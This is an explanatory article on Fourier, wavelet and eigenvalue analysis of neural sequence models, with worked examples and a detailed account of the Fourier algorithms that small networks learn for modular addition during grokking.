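# Fourier, wavelet and spectral analysis of neural sequence models

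## Frequencies, time axes and sequence models

Spectral analysis of neural sequence models is a branch of interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A sequence model takes an ordered list of items, usually the words of a text, and makes a prediction, most often of the next item. In each run, it computes many intermediate values, called activations, using numbers set by training, called weights. Researchers who use spectral methods arrange some of these activations or weights in order, split the resulting list into waves, and look for the strongest frequencies. The mathematics is standard signal processing, but interpreting the results is harder because a strong wave can come from the model's algorithm, the statistics of its training data, or the way the analyst prepared the list.

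### Three kinds of sequence model

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts from a stored vector for each token, its embedding. From then on it keeps one vector per token, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds to it. Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, write the rule as

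$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \Delta_l(x_l),$$

where $l$ counts layers and $\Delta_l$ is the sum of two updates. Attention supplies one of them by mixing in information from other positions, with weights that depend on content. A multilayer perceptron, a small network that acts on each position separately, supplies the other. In models that generate text, attention reaches only the current and earlier positions. Designers usually have to add word order explicitly, often by rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that grows with position.

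A recurrent network processes one item at a time and updates its hidden state by $h_t = \varphi(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the current input and $\varphi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Because the same matrix $W$ acts at every step, its eigenvalues largely determine how a small disturbance decays or oscillates. A linear state-space model removes the nonlinearity from the recurrence, so that $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, with output $y_t = C h_t$. Practical versions stack many of these recurrences with nonlinear layers between them.

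In a stable linear system with constant $A$, $B$ and $C$, a sinusoidal input produces a sinusoidal output of the same frequency, with a different amplitude and phase, once the initial transient has died away. *Phase Structure in Rotary Attention* (Chachamovits, 2026) points out that attention is not a linear time-invariant filter, because its weights depend on content, layer and context. A sinusoidal input to attention therefore need not produce a sinusoid of the same frequency. We can always describe a transformer's activations by their frequencies, but this doesn't show that its layers operate on those frequencies.

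### The discrete Fourier transform on eight numbers

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of $N$ values $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ as a sum of $N$ waves. In the form that Bamieh (2018), in *Discovering Transforms*, uses, the transform and its inverse are

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}, \qquad x_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} X_k\, e^{2\pi i k n/N}.$$

Since $e^{-i\theta} = \cos\theta - i\sin\theta$, each $X_k$ compares the list with a cosine and a sine that complete $k$ cycles over its length. The power at frequency $k$ is $|X_k|^2$, and the phase is the angle of the complex number $X_k$. Some authors multiply $X_k$ by $1/\sqrt{N}$, so power values from two papers can be compared only after checking which convention each uses.

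Suppose a neuron's activation over eight tokens is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, which is a cosine with two full cycles. The transform gives $X_2 = X_6 = 4$ and zero elsewhere, so the power is 16 at both $k=2$ and $k=6$. For real-valued lists, the upper half of the spectrum mirrors the lower half, so people normally plot only $k = 0$ to $N/2$. Shifting the pattern one token to the right gives 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1. The power at $k=2$ is still 16, but the phase changes from 0 to −90 degrees.

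Neighbouring frequencies differ by one cycle per $N$ tokens. This spacing is called the frequency resolution, or bin width. *Continuous and Discrete-Time Filters* (2026) gives it as the sampling rate divided by the number of samples (times $2\pi$ in radians). A window of eight tokens therefore has bins only for periods of 8, 4, 2.67 and 2 tokens. A window of 512 tokens separates short periods much more finely, but its longest periods are still far apart, at 512, 256 and about 171 tokens, so no bin matches a rhythm that repeats every 350 tokens.

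A wave whose period falls between the bins does not produce a single clean peak. Take 2.5 cycles over the eight tokens instead of two. The powers at $k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$ come out as 1.0, 1.4, 7.8, 5.8 and 1.0. The signal still contains one wave, yet every bin has some power, an effect called leakage. To see why, write the cosine as a pair of rotating arrows and multiply by the test wave. For true frequency $f$, the sum over tokens then contains the terms $e^{2\pi i (f-k)n/N}$, each an arrow turned a little further than the last. When $f-k$ is a whole number other than zero (and not a multiple of $N$), the arrows make complete turns and cancel. Otherwise they leave a remainder of length

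$$\left|\frac{\sin \pi(f-k)}{\sin(\pi(f-k)/N)}\right|,$$

which is largest when $k$ is close to $f$. Richardson and Eddy (2018), in *The Sliding Window Discrete Fourier Transform*, show the same thing for 2.375 cycles in a window of eight, where the nearest bin, $k=2$, receives the largest share and no bin is empty. *Continuous and Discrete-Time Filters* explains leakage by a jump at the edge of the window. The transform treats the list as one period of an endless repetition. A wave of 2.5 cycles would reach −1 at the ninth token, whereas the repeated list starts again at +1, and building that jump takes many frequencies.

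Slow drift also leaks across frequencies, and for neural activations this may be the more common problem. The list 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 contains no oscillation, but its powers at $k = 1$ to $4$ are about 109, 32, 19 and 16. *Quantifying Rapid Variability in Accreting Compact Objects*, a paper on X-ray astronomy, explains that a trend across the window generally produces power that falls as the inverse square of frequency, which can hide a steeper true spectrum. An activation that simply grows over the context will have the same effect. Subtracting the trend first, or tapering the ends of the window towards zero, removes much of this leakage.

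Aliasing makes a wave that is too fast for the sampling rate look like a slower one. A cosine with six cycles in eight tokens takes the values 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, the same as the two-cycle wave above, because $\cos(2\pi \cdot 6n/8) = \cos(2\pi n - 2\pi \cdot 2n/8) = \cos(2\pi \cdot 2n/8)$ when $n$ is a whole number. The fastest wave one can identify has two samples per cycle (the Nyquist frequency, $k = N/2$). Anything faster folds back below that frequency, which is why course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call half the sampling rate the folding frequency. A token-by-token activation has no values between tokens, so there is no hidden faster wave. Aliasing becomes a risk when the analyst keeps only some of the data points. If a laboratory saves a model every 1,000 training steps, an oscillation with a period of 1,200 steps will look like one with a period of 6,000.

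### Signals that change along the sequence

A power spectrum does not show where in a sequence a pattern occurs. For example, the list 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 1, −1, which alternates only in its second half, has powers 0, 1.2, 0, 6.8 and 16 at $k = 0$ to $4$. Moving the alternating part to the first half leaves all the powers unchanged, because a circular shift changes only the phases. This is a serious limitation for text, which is full of local events such as tables, quotations and blocks of code.

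One remedy, used by Richardson and Eddy, is to slide a short window along the signal and compute a separate transform at each position. Their example signal oscillates with a period of 8 steps between steps 31 and 94 and is zero elsewhere. A 16-step window shows high power at the right frequency when it lies inside the burst and no power when it lies outside. Windows that straddle an edge of the burst show power at all frequencies, even though the window is exactly two periods long. The window length also limits the frequency resolution, so a 16-step window cannot separate frequencies that differ by less than about one cycle per 16 steps.

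A wavelet transform lets the window length vary with the frequency. A wavelet is a short wave $\psi(t)$ that dies out on both sides. One stretches it by a scale $a$, moves it to a position $b$, and measures how well it matches the signal $s(t)$ there:

$$W(a,b) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{a}} \int s(t)\, \psi\!\left(\frac{t-b}{a}\right) dt.$$

Small scales give a short wave that picks out fast, brief events; large scales give a long wave for slow ones. Chakrabarti and colleagues use the Morlet wavelet $\psi(t) = e^{-t^2/2}\cos(5t)$, whose period at scale $a$ is about $1.26a$ steps. At scale 1 that is below the two-sample limit, so the coefficients there depend heavily on how the analyst filled in the signal between samples. (They used straight lines.)

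The discrete wavelet transform uses only scales that are each double the last, and it needs no interpolation. For the simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, the finest-scale coefficients are the differences within successive pairs, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. For the burst above, they are 0, 0, 1.41 and 1.41, and every coarser coefficient is zero. The two nonzero coefficients show both how fast the signal alternates and where. The discrete transform therefore does localise energy along the signal, although on a coarser grid than the continuous transform. Chakrabarti and colleagues avoid the discrete version because, they say, it does not.

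### Two meanings of "spectral"

In machine learning, "spectrum" can also mean the eigenvalues or singular values of a matrix. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor; singular values play a similar role for matrices that need not be square. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) use the word this way in *Spectral Lens*. They collect activations from many token positions in transformer language models, compute the covariance between activation dimensions, sort its eigenvalues and measure how steeply they fall. Runs that reach the same loss with different batch sizes have different eigenvalue curves, and the slope early in training predicts fairly well which batch size will need the fewest tokens. The eigenvalues are plotted against rank rather than frequency, and shuffling the token positions would leave them unchanged, although it would scramble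 a Fourier spectrum taken along the text.

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses this matrix calculation. It subtracts the mean from a set of vectors and finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. PCA can also be done with the Gram matrix, which contains the dot products between the centred vectors. Its eigenvectors, suitably scaled, give the vectors' coordinates along the principal components.

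Waves appear in this calculation when the matrix has a certain symmetry. Let the entry in row $j$ and column $n$ depend only on the difference $j-n$, counted round a circle of $N$ positions, so that $M_{jn} = c_{j-n}$ with indices modulo $N$. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Try the wave $v_n = e^{2\pi i m n/N}$ as an eigenvector:

$$(Mv)_j = \sum_{n} c_{j-n}\, e^{2\pi i m n/N} = \sum_{r} c_r\, e^{2\pi i m (j-r)/N} = \Big(\sum_r c_r\, e^{-2\pi i m r/N}\Big)\, v_j .$$

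The middle step substitutes $r = j-n$. Because the positions wrap round, $r$ runs over the same $N$ values for every $j$, so the bracket does not depend on $j$. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is the discrete Fourier transform of the first column at the wave's frequency. Bamieh argues in the opposite direction, deriving the Fourier transform by finding the eigenvectors that all circulant matrices share. If the entries depend on distance alone, so that $c_r = c_{-r}$, then frequencies $m$ and $-m$ have the same real eigenvalue, and a cosine and a sine can replace the two complex waves.

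For a case small enough to check by hand, imagine vectors for the four seasons, with a dot product of 4 between a season and itself, 2 between neighbours and 1 between opposites:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4&2&1&2\\ 2&4&2&1\\ 1&2&4&2\\ 2&1&2&4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 9, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) have eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 1. Centring removes the constant vector, so the two leading principal components are a cosine and a sine, and plotting one against the other puts spring, summer, autumn and winter at equal steps round a circle. A pair of directions along which some quantity appears as a sine and a cosine is called a Fourier feature. This derivation used only a table of similarities that depend on distance.

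Park (2025), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, shows that when shifting a signal around a circle does not change its probability, PCA on enough samples returns Fourier modes. Each eigenvalue is approximately the average power at that mode's frequency, so the eigenvalue plot and the power spectrum contain approximately the same values in a different order. Real sequences often do not wrap around. The years from 1900 to 1999, unlike the months, do not return to their starting point. For such sequences, *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) notes that the eigenvectors only approximate Fourier modes, and only away from the ends.

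### The possible axes of analysis

A frequency has meaning only relative to the quantity on the horizontal axis. In the seasons example, that quantity was the season itself, so the waves ran from spring to winter regardless of the order of words in any text. Analyses of sequence models use five different axes.

| Axis of analysis | A signal along it | What a period of 10 means |
|---|---|---|
| Token position | One neuron's activation at each token of a text | Similar activations every ten tokens |
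| Recurrent step | One coordinate of the hidden state after each update | Similar states every ten updates |
| Layer | One direction of a token's residual stream, read layer by layer | Similar values every ten layers |
| Training step | The gradient of one weight at each update | Similar gradients every ten updates of the weights |
| Token value | One coordinate of the embeddings of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on | Similar coordinates for 7, 17 and 27 |

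Token position is the closest thing to time in a transformer. In *Language Through a Prism*, Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020) treat each neuron of the language model BERT as a signal along this axis, reasoning that parts of speech change from word to word while topics change slowly. In a recurrent network that updates once per token, token position and recurrent step are the same. If the network keeps updating without input, the step number increases but the token position doesn't.

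The layer axis is very short. A 12-layer transformer gives 13 values per token, counting the embedding, and so only six frequencies above zero. A peak at one of them can be compared with only five others. There is also no strong reason to expect evenly paced behaviour from one layer to the next, since each layer has its own weights.

Training steps give the longest signals. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, use them to study grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but generalises much later. They suspected that the slow part of each weight's gradient drives the late generalisation, so they averaged the last 100 gradients and added five times that average to the current one. A small transformer learning to multiply modulo 97 then reached 95 percent accuracy after 2,940 steps rather than 39,890. Training failed to converge when they switched to the slow part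 alone after the network had overfitted, so the fast part matters too. A version that uses less memory replaces the window with a running average, $\mu_t = \alpha\mu_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)g_t$ for gradient $g_t$, which is a linear state-space model with a single number as its state.

The best-known Fourier features are those for numbers, and they vary along token value. Researchers find them by arranging the embeddings of the tokens 0 to 99 in numerical order and applying a Fourier transform to each coordinate down the list. A peak at period 10 means that the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit have something in common. It does not mean that anything repeats every ten words, or that any activation rises and falls as the model reads. The spectrum can be computed from stored weights without running the model. The sinusoids in small networks trained on modular addition (addition that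 wraps round, as on a clock) also vary along token value. They are easily mistaken for evidence of temporal processing because the formulas are the same for both axes.

The order along the axis must also be meaningful. Chachamovits observes that the ID numbers of tokens in a model's vocabulary are arbitrary, so a Fourier transform along them is not automatically meaningful. Numbers, months and years, by contrast, have a natural order.

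### Probes and interventions

A spectrum describes activations. Two further tools help to connect it with what a model represents and does.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity from a fixed model's activations. Tamkin and colleagues removed all but one band of frequencies from BERT's activations and trained probes on what remained. Probes for part of speech did best with the highest-frequency band, and probes for topic with the lowest-frequency band. These results are good evidence about where information is available but weak evidence that the model uses it, because the probe is not part of the model. For example, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, can read the year from sinusoidal components of simple word embeddings, which come from counts of words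 appearing together and do no date arithmetic.

Causal interventions test whether a model uses part of an activation by editing it during a run and checking whether later activations or the output change. The edit may delete a component, replace it with its value from a different input, or push it in a chosen direction. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) gives a simple example from a vision transformer, which treats image patches as tokens. The experimenters split an activation into features with a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a small number of active features), set the five most active features to zero, and rebuild the activation from the rest.

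The same method works with frequencies. The researcher transforms the activations along the chosen axis, sets one frequency to zero, transforms back and continues the run. Any large deletion can reduce accuracy just by pushing activations outside the range they had in training. A drop in accuracy is therefore much stronger evidence that the model uses the deleted frequency if deleting another frequency of equal power does little harm.

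## How networks add on a circle

Small networks trained on modular addition are the clearest case in which frequencies inside a network are parts of a working algorithm. The task is to compute $(a+b) \bmod p$, the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by a fixed number $p$. On a clock, for example, $p=12$, and five hours after nine is two. The network receives each number from 0 to $p-1$ as a separate token, so the input doesn't show that 4 comes after 3. The network must choose one of $p$ possible answers. Frequency $k$ means $k$ cycles as the token's value goes from 0 to $p-1$.

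### Adding angles

Write $w_k = 2\pi k/p$ for the angle that one unit covers at frequency $k$. The algorithm starts by replacing $a$ with a point on a circle, whose coordinates are $x_a = \cos(w_k a)$ and $y_a = \sin(w_k a)$, and it treats $b$ the same way. It then multiplies these coordinates to get the point for the sum, using the standard identities for the cosine and sine of two added angles:

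$$x_{a+b} = x_a x_b - y_a y_b, \qquad y_{a+b} = y_a x_b + x_a y_b.$$

Finally, it gives every candidate answer $c$ a score, adding up over the frequencies in use:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Each cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The network can compute the score without multiplying any more activations together, because $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ equals $\cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$, and the factors that depend on $c$ can be fixed weights.

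With $p=7$, $a=3$ and $b=6$, the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, the number 3 is at 154.3 degrees, with coordinates (−0.901, 0.434), and 6 is at 308.6 degrees, with coordinates (0.623, −0.782). The product formulas give (−0.223, 0.975), the point for 2, at 102.9 degrees. Taking the remainder requires no separate step, because nine sevenths of a turn end at the same place as two sevenths. The scores with frequencies 1, 2 and 3 are as follows.

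| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Every wrong answer gets the same three cosines in a different order. For any odd $p$, the cosines at all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies sum to $(p-1)/2$ for the right answer and $-1/2$ for every other answer. The $-1/2$ comes from the same cancellation of rotating arrows that keeps a whole-number frequency from leaking into other bins.

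A single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang et al., 2024) states as an identity that, for prime $p$ and any nonzero $k$, the $c$ that maximises $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ is $(a+b) \bmod p$. But the margin is small. For $p=113$, the right answer scores 1 and the runner-up scores $\cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.9985$, whichever frequency the network uses. A network turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. To make the right answer a hundred times as probable as the runner-up, the network would have to multiply the scores by about 3,000.

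Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding their scores helps single out the right one. At frequency 14, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 8 away from the right answer, but at frequency 35 they score −0.99. An answer 16 away scores 0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.96 at frequency 35, but −0.65 at frequency 52. With equal weights on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the right answer scores 5 and no other scores more than about 2.6. Multiplying these scores by 2 is then enough for the hundredfold ratio.

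### A transformer trained on addition modulo 113

Those five frequencies come from a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* on inputs of the form "a b =", with $p=113$. It had a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and a multilayer perceptron with 512 neurons. Each neuron used the ReLU function, which passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The training set contained 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network fit the training pairs quickly but did well on the remaining pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a pattern called grokking.

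A Fourier transform of the embeddings along token value showed appreciable power at six of 56 possible frequencies. The later layers used five of these, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. The same waves appeared at each stage of the computation. In two attention heads, the weight on each number was a wave in that number's value, as was the vector the head copied, at the same frequency. Multiplying the weight by the vector gives the products that the angle formulas need. These two heads worked only at frequencies 35 and 52, so the products at the other three presumably came from the perceptron. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85 percent of the variance.

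The output weights fit the last step of the algorithm. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine in $c$ for each of the five key frequencies, made up almost all of the matrix that maps neurons to answer scores (usually called logits), leaving a residual under 0.55 percent of the matrix's norm. Along each direction, a multiple of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ accounted for at least 90 percent of the variance in the neurons' activity. A weighted sum of the five functions $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the scores. This is much stronger evidence than a peak in a spectrum, because each stage produces the waves that the next step of the algorithm needs. Later authors call this the Clock algorithm, and according to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), transformers can also learn another algorithm, called Pizza, from the same task.

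### Deleting and keeping frequencies

Nanda and colleagues then deleted chosen frequencies from the scores and measured the loss. For each candidate answer, the scores over all pairs $(a,b)$ form a 113-by-113 table, which a two-dimensional Fourier transform splits into waves in $a$ and $b$. The loss is the average negative log probability of the right answer. Uniform guessing among 113 answers has a loss of 4.7, and the intact network's loss was $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$.

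Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the rest of the scores had been mild noise. Edits further upstream, to the neurons' activity, gave a similar result. Removing the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing, and keeping only those ten halved the original loss.

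They repeated the work with four other sets of random starting weights. Each network used three or four key frequencies, which varied from network to network. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else lowered it, as before.

If a network had simply stored the addition table, with a high score for the right answer and zero for the rest, its scores would contain all 56 frequencies in equal amounts. Removing five would hardly matter. Keeping only five would leave the right answer on top but with about 4 percent of its former lead, so accuracy would stay high while the loss rose. The collapse after removal and the fall in loss after retention are therefore strong evidence against a stored table, but high accuracy after retention is not. No other frequency in these networks has comparable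 power, so nobody can check, as a control, whether deleting an equally strong but irrelevant one would do less damage.

Nanda and colleagues use the same edits to track the algorithm through training. They define the restricted loss as the loss when only the key frequencies and the constant term remain in the scores. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies deleted. If the network has only memorised its examples, the excluded loss should stay low, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies.

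During the first 1,400 passes, both the training loss and the excluded loss fell, as one would expect from memorisation. From then until about pass 9,400 the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The circular algorithm was forming during a period in which the usual curves looked flat. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000 the test loss suddenly dropped. The weights also shrank sharply in this period, and the embeddings became more concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues attribute this last phase to weight decay, a standard training rule that pulls every weight towards zero and so favours the solution with smaller weights. The measures have one large limitation as a forecasting tool: one has to know the final network's key frequencies to compute them. (They suggest a way round this, which is to exclude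 each of the 56 frequencies in turn and take the largest loss.)

### A solution written by hand

A simpler network shows how an ordinary neuron can multiply. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, studied two-layer networks whose neurons add up their inputs and square the result, and wrote down weights that solve the task. A neuron with frequency $k$ computes

$$\big[\cos(w_k a + \varphi_1) + \cos(w_k b + \varphi_2)\big]^2 .$$

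Expanding the square gives a cross term $2\cos(\cdot)\cos(\cdot)$, which equals a wave in $a+b$ plus a wave in $a-b$. The output weight from this neuron to answer $c$ is $\cos(w_k c + \varphi_3)$. Multiplying it by the wave in $a+b$ produces, among other terms,

$$\tfrac12\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c) + \varphi_1 + \varphi_2 - \varphi_3\big).$$

Gromov chooses the phases so that $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 = \varphi_3$. The extra phases then vanish from this term in every neuron, and the terms add up at the right answer. The unwanted terms keep a leftover phase. If $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are random, the leftover phases are random too, and the unwanted terms nearly cancel when there are many neurons. A wider network therefore does better without new frequencies, because the extra neurons only supply more phases for the cancellation.

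Training produces nearly the same weights. In Gromov's trained networks, the quantity $\varphi_1+\varphi_2-\varphi_3$ clustered tightly around zero, and the phases cancelled the unwanted terms better than random phases do. These networks also grokked under plain gradient descent without explicit regularisation such as weight decay, whereas those of Nanda and colleagues grokked only with some regularisation. The two studies used different architectures and loss functions, so weight decay may speed up grokking in Gromov's setting and be necessary in that of Nanda and colleagues.

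The construction extends to any task of the form $f_1(a) + f_2(b) \bmod p$ by replacing $a$ with $f_1(a)$ and $b$ with $f_2(b)$ inside the cosines. For $(a+b)^2$, Gromov's solution reaches only about 50 percent accuracy, because a square has two roots and the output layer cannot choose between them. Li and colleagues extend the construction to the sum of $n$ inputs, using neurons that raise their total to the $n$th power. They prove that when the weights of a wide enough network maximize the worst-case lead for the right answer, under a particular limit on weight size, each neuron has a single frequency, its input phases add up to its output phase, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach these weights, but in their experiment with four inputs, $p=47$ and 2,944 neurons, the trained neurons spread almost evenly over all 23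 frequencies.

### How random weights pick the frequencies

None of this explains why a neuron that starts with random weights, and hence a mixture of all frequencies, ends up with a single frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed answer so far. Its main experiments use $p=23$ and 512 ReLU neurons. Both inputs pass through the same weights, so a trained neuron has one input wave, with phase $\phi$, and one output wave, with phase $\psi$. Across neurons, $\psi = 2\phi$, which is Gromov's condition with equal input phases. All 11 frequencies were present, and the neurons at each frequency had phases spread evenly around the circle.

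Sharing the input weights has a cost. Squaring also produces a wave in $2a$, with phase $2\phi$, and the output phase now cancels it exactly. He and colleagues prove that for squaring neurons with evenly spread phases the scores are proportional to

$$-1 + \frac{p}{2}\,[c = a+b] + \frac{p}{4}\,[c = 2a] + \frac{p}{4}\,[c = 2b],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo $p$ and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the answer 8 scores 10.5, the answers 6 and 10 score 4.75 each, and everything else scores −1. The two false peaks do no damage once the weights are large enough for the softmax to suppress them.

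A substitution test shows that the squaring part of the neuron matters most. He et al. took a network trained with ReLU and replaced the ReLU at test time. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with $|x|$, $x^2$ or $x^4$, but fell to about 4 percent, which is chance, with $x$ or $x^3$. ReLU is the average of $x$ and $|x|$, and the contributions from $x$ cancel across the evenly spread phases. He et al. also built networks by hand, each with 128 neurons and a restricted set of frequencies. The average loss fell from 1.64 with one frequency to 0.6 with two, 0.03 with four and $7 \times 10^{-15}$ with all 11.

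The account of training starts from small weights. He and colleagues show that in this regime, with squaring neurons and the full addition table as training data, each frequency in each neuron grows almost independently of the others. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the sizes of its input and output waves and $D = 2\phi - \psi$ the phase mismatch. Then

$$\dot\alpha \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \dot\beta \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \dot D \approx -p\Big(4\beta - \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin D,$$

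where the dot means rate of change during training. A small mismatch makes the waves grow faster, and the mismatch itself shrinks towards zero (as long as $\alpha < 2\beta$).

This growth magnifies small initial differences. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron both have $D=0$ and $\alpha = \sqrt2\,\beta$. The equations reduce to $\dot\beta = 2p\beta^2$, with solution $\beta(t) = \beta_0/(1 - 2p\beta_0 t)$. If $\beta$ starts 10 percent larger for one frequency than for the other, it is 11 times as large by the time it has grown a hundredfold. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate. When all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest phase mismatch dominates.

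The theory covers only early training. With ReLU neurons, He and colleagues observe some leakage into multiples of the main frequency and prove that the push towards the $r$th multiple falls off as $1/r^2$. The theory also doesn't explain why the 113-number transformers kept only three to five frequencies while these networks kept all 11. One plausible reason is that all the neurons in a transformer read from the same embeddings, so they cannot develop independently.

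Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves that training does not always give a neuron a single frequency. The counterexample is one ReLU neuron, trained without weight decay, that starts out active for just one pair of inputs and has a strongly negative weight to the right answer. Training pushes its activity down to zero, where it gets no gradient, so its weights freeze as a spike at one number. A spike has equal power at all frequencies, so for $p=113$ each frequency holds only 1.8 percent of the power. Random starting weights lead to this outcome with nonzero probability, but for large $p$ the probability must be tiny, because the neuron has to be silent on all but one of the $p^2$ pairs. The result rules out any claim that gradient descent always produces pure waves. It does not contradict He and colleagues, whose theorems assume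 small weights and mostly concern squaring neurons.

Weight decay filters out neurons that grow too slowly. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained two-layer networks with 2,000 neurons on addition modulo 113, with random answers for 10 percent of the training pairs. Most neurons shrank to nothing, and those that grew were concentrated on one frequency. Without weight decay, the network memorised every training pair and failed on new ones. With moderate weight decay, it generalised and did not fit the random answers. With stronger weight decay, it learned nothing.

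Wang and colleagues also tested whether an equation keeping only the leading terms of the gradient could predict each neuron's eventual frequency. About half of the 50 neurons settled on a single frequency, and the prediction was right for 93 percent of those. The test was small, with only three possible frequencies at $p=7$, but the accuracy is still well above chance.

Studies differ somewhat on whether periodic structure appears during memorisation. Nanda and colleagues found that the network did not yet use the key frequencies at that stage, and Gromov saw no periodic structure in the weights during overfitting. By contrast, He and colleagues, who trained on 75 percent of the pairs rather than 30, found that single frequencies had begun to stand out by the time the network had memorised its examples, though with noise that weight decay later removed. The larger training set may explain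 the difference by starting the circular solution earlier.

### Interventions on a hundred networks

Nanda and colleagues edited five networks of the main type. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) later applied similar edits to 100 networks in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, a study of why multilingual models generalise across languages. They trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 113 in two artificial "languages", each with its own tokens for the numbers 0 to 112. They used five training conditions, with 20 networks in each.

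To check whether the networks used Fourier components, the researchers recorded the perceptron's activations for all 12,769 pairs and took a two-dimensional Fourier transform. They looked at waves in $a+b$ for addition and $a-b$ for subtraction, and selected the five frequencies with the most power. In the retention test, they kept only the average activation and those five components. In the removal test, they deleted the five components and kept everything else.

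| Training tasks | Task tested | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, five components kept | Fall in accuracy, five removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Addition, two copies | Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Subtraction | Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Addition and subtraction | Addition | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Addition and maximum | Addition | 0.995 | 0.941 | 0.987 |

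Removing these components reduced accuracy to about chance in every condition, and the smallest drop in any network was 0.961. Riemenschneider and Frank conclude that a few components are both sufficient and necessary. The evidence for necessity is stronger, since a network with a stored table would also pass a retention test scored by accuracy but would not collapse after removal. Because the removal changes internal activations, it also shows that the rest of the network depends on these components and cannot compensate for their loss.

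Two choices limit how widely the result applies. The experimenters fixed the number of components at five in advance, which may explain why retention worked less well in the networks that also learned to find the larger of two numbers. They also kept only networks with at least 98 percent accuracy on unseen pairs in every task and language. For addition alone, all of the first 20 runs passed, but to get enough networks they needed 51 runs for subtraction and 72 for addition with maximum. The findings therefore hold for networks that mastered the task, and are little evidence about those that failed.

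### Why the task suits Fourier analysis

Modular addition has exact translation symmetry, because raising $a$ by 1 always raises the right answer by 1, wrapping round to 0 at the end. Wang and colleagues use this symmetry to explain where the waves come from. For each first input $a$, they make a table with a row for each second input $b$ and a column for each possible answer, with a 1 where row $b$ meets column $a+b$ and 0s elsewhere. The table is a circulant matrix, a pure shift by $a$ places, so its eigenvectors are the Fourier waves whatever $a$ is. When the weights are small, these tables appear in the leading terms of the gradient, which is why the frequencies grow separately. He and colleagues had started by writing the weights as waves, whereas Wang and colleagues derive the waves from the training data.

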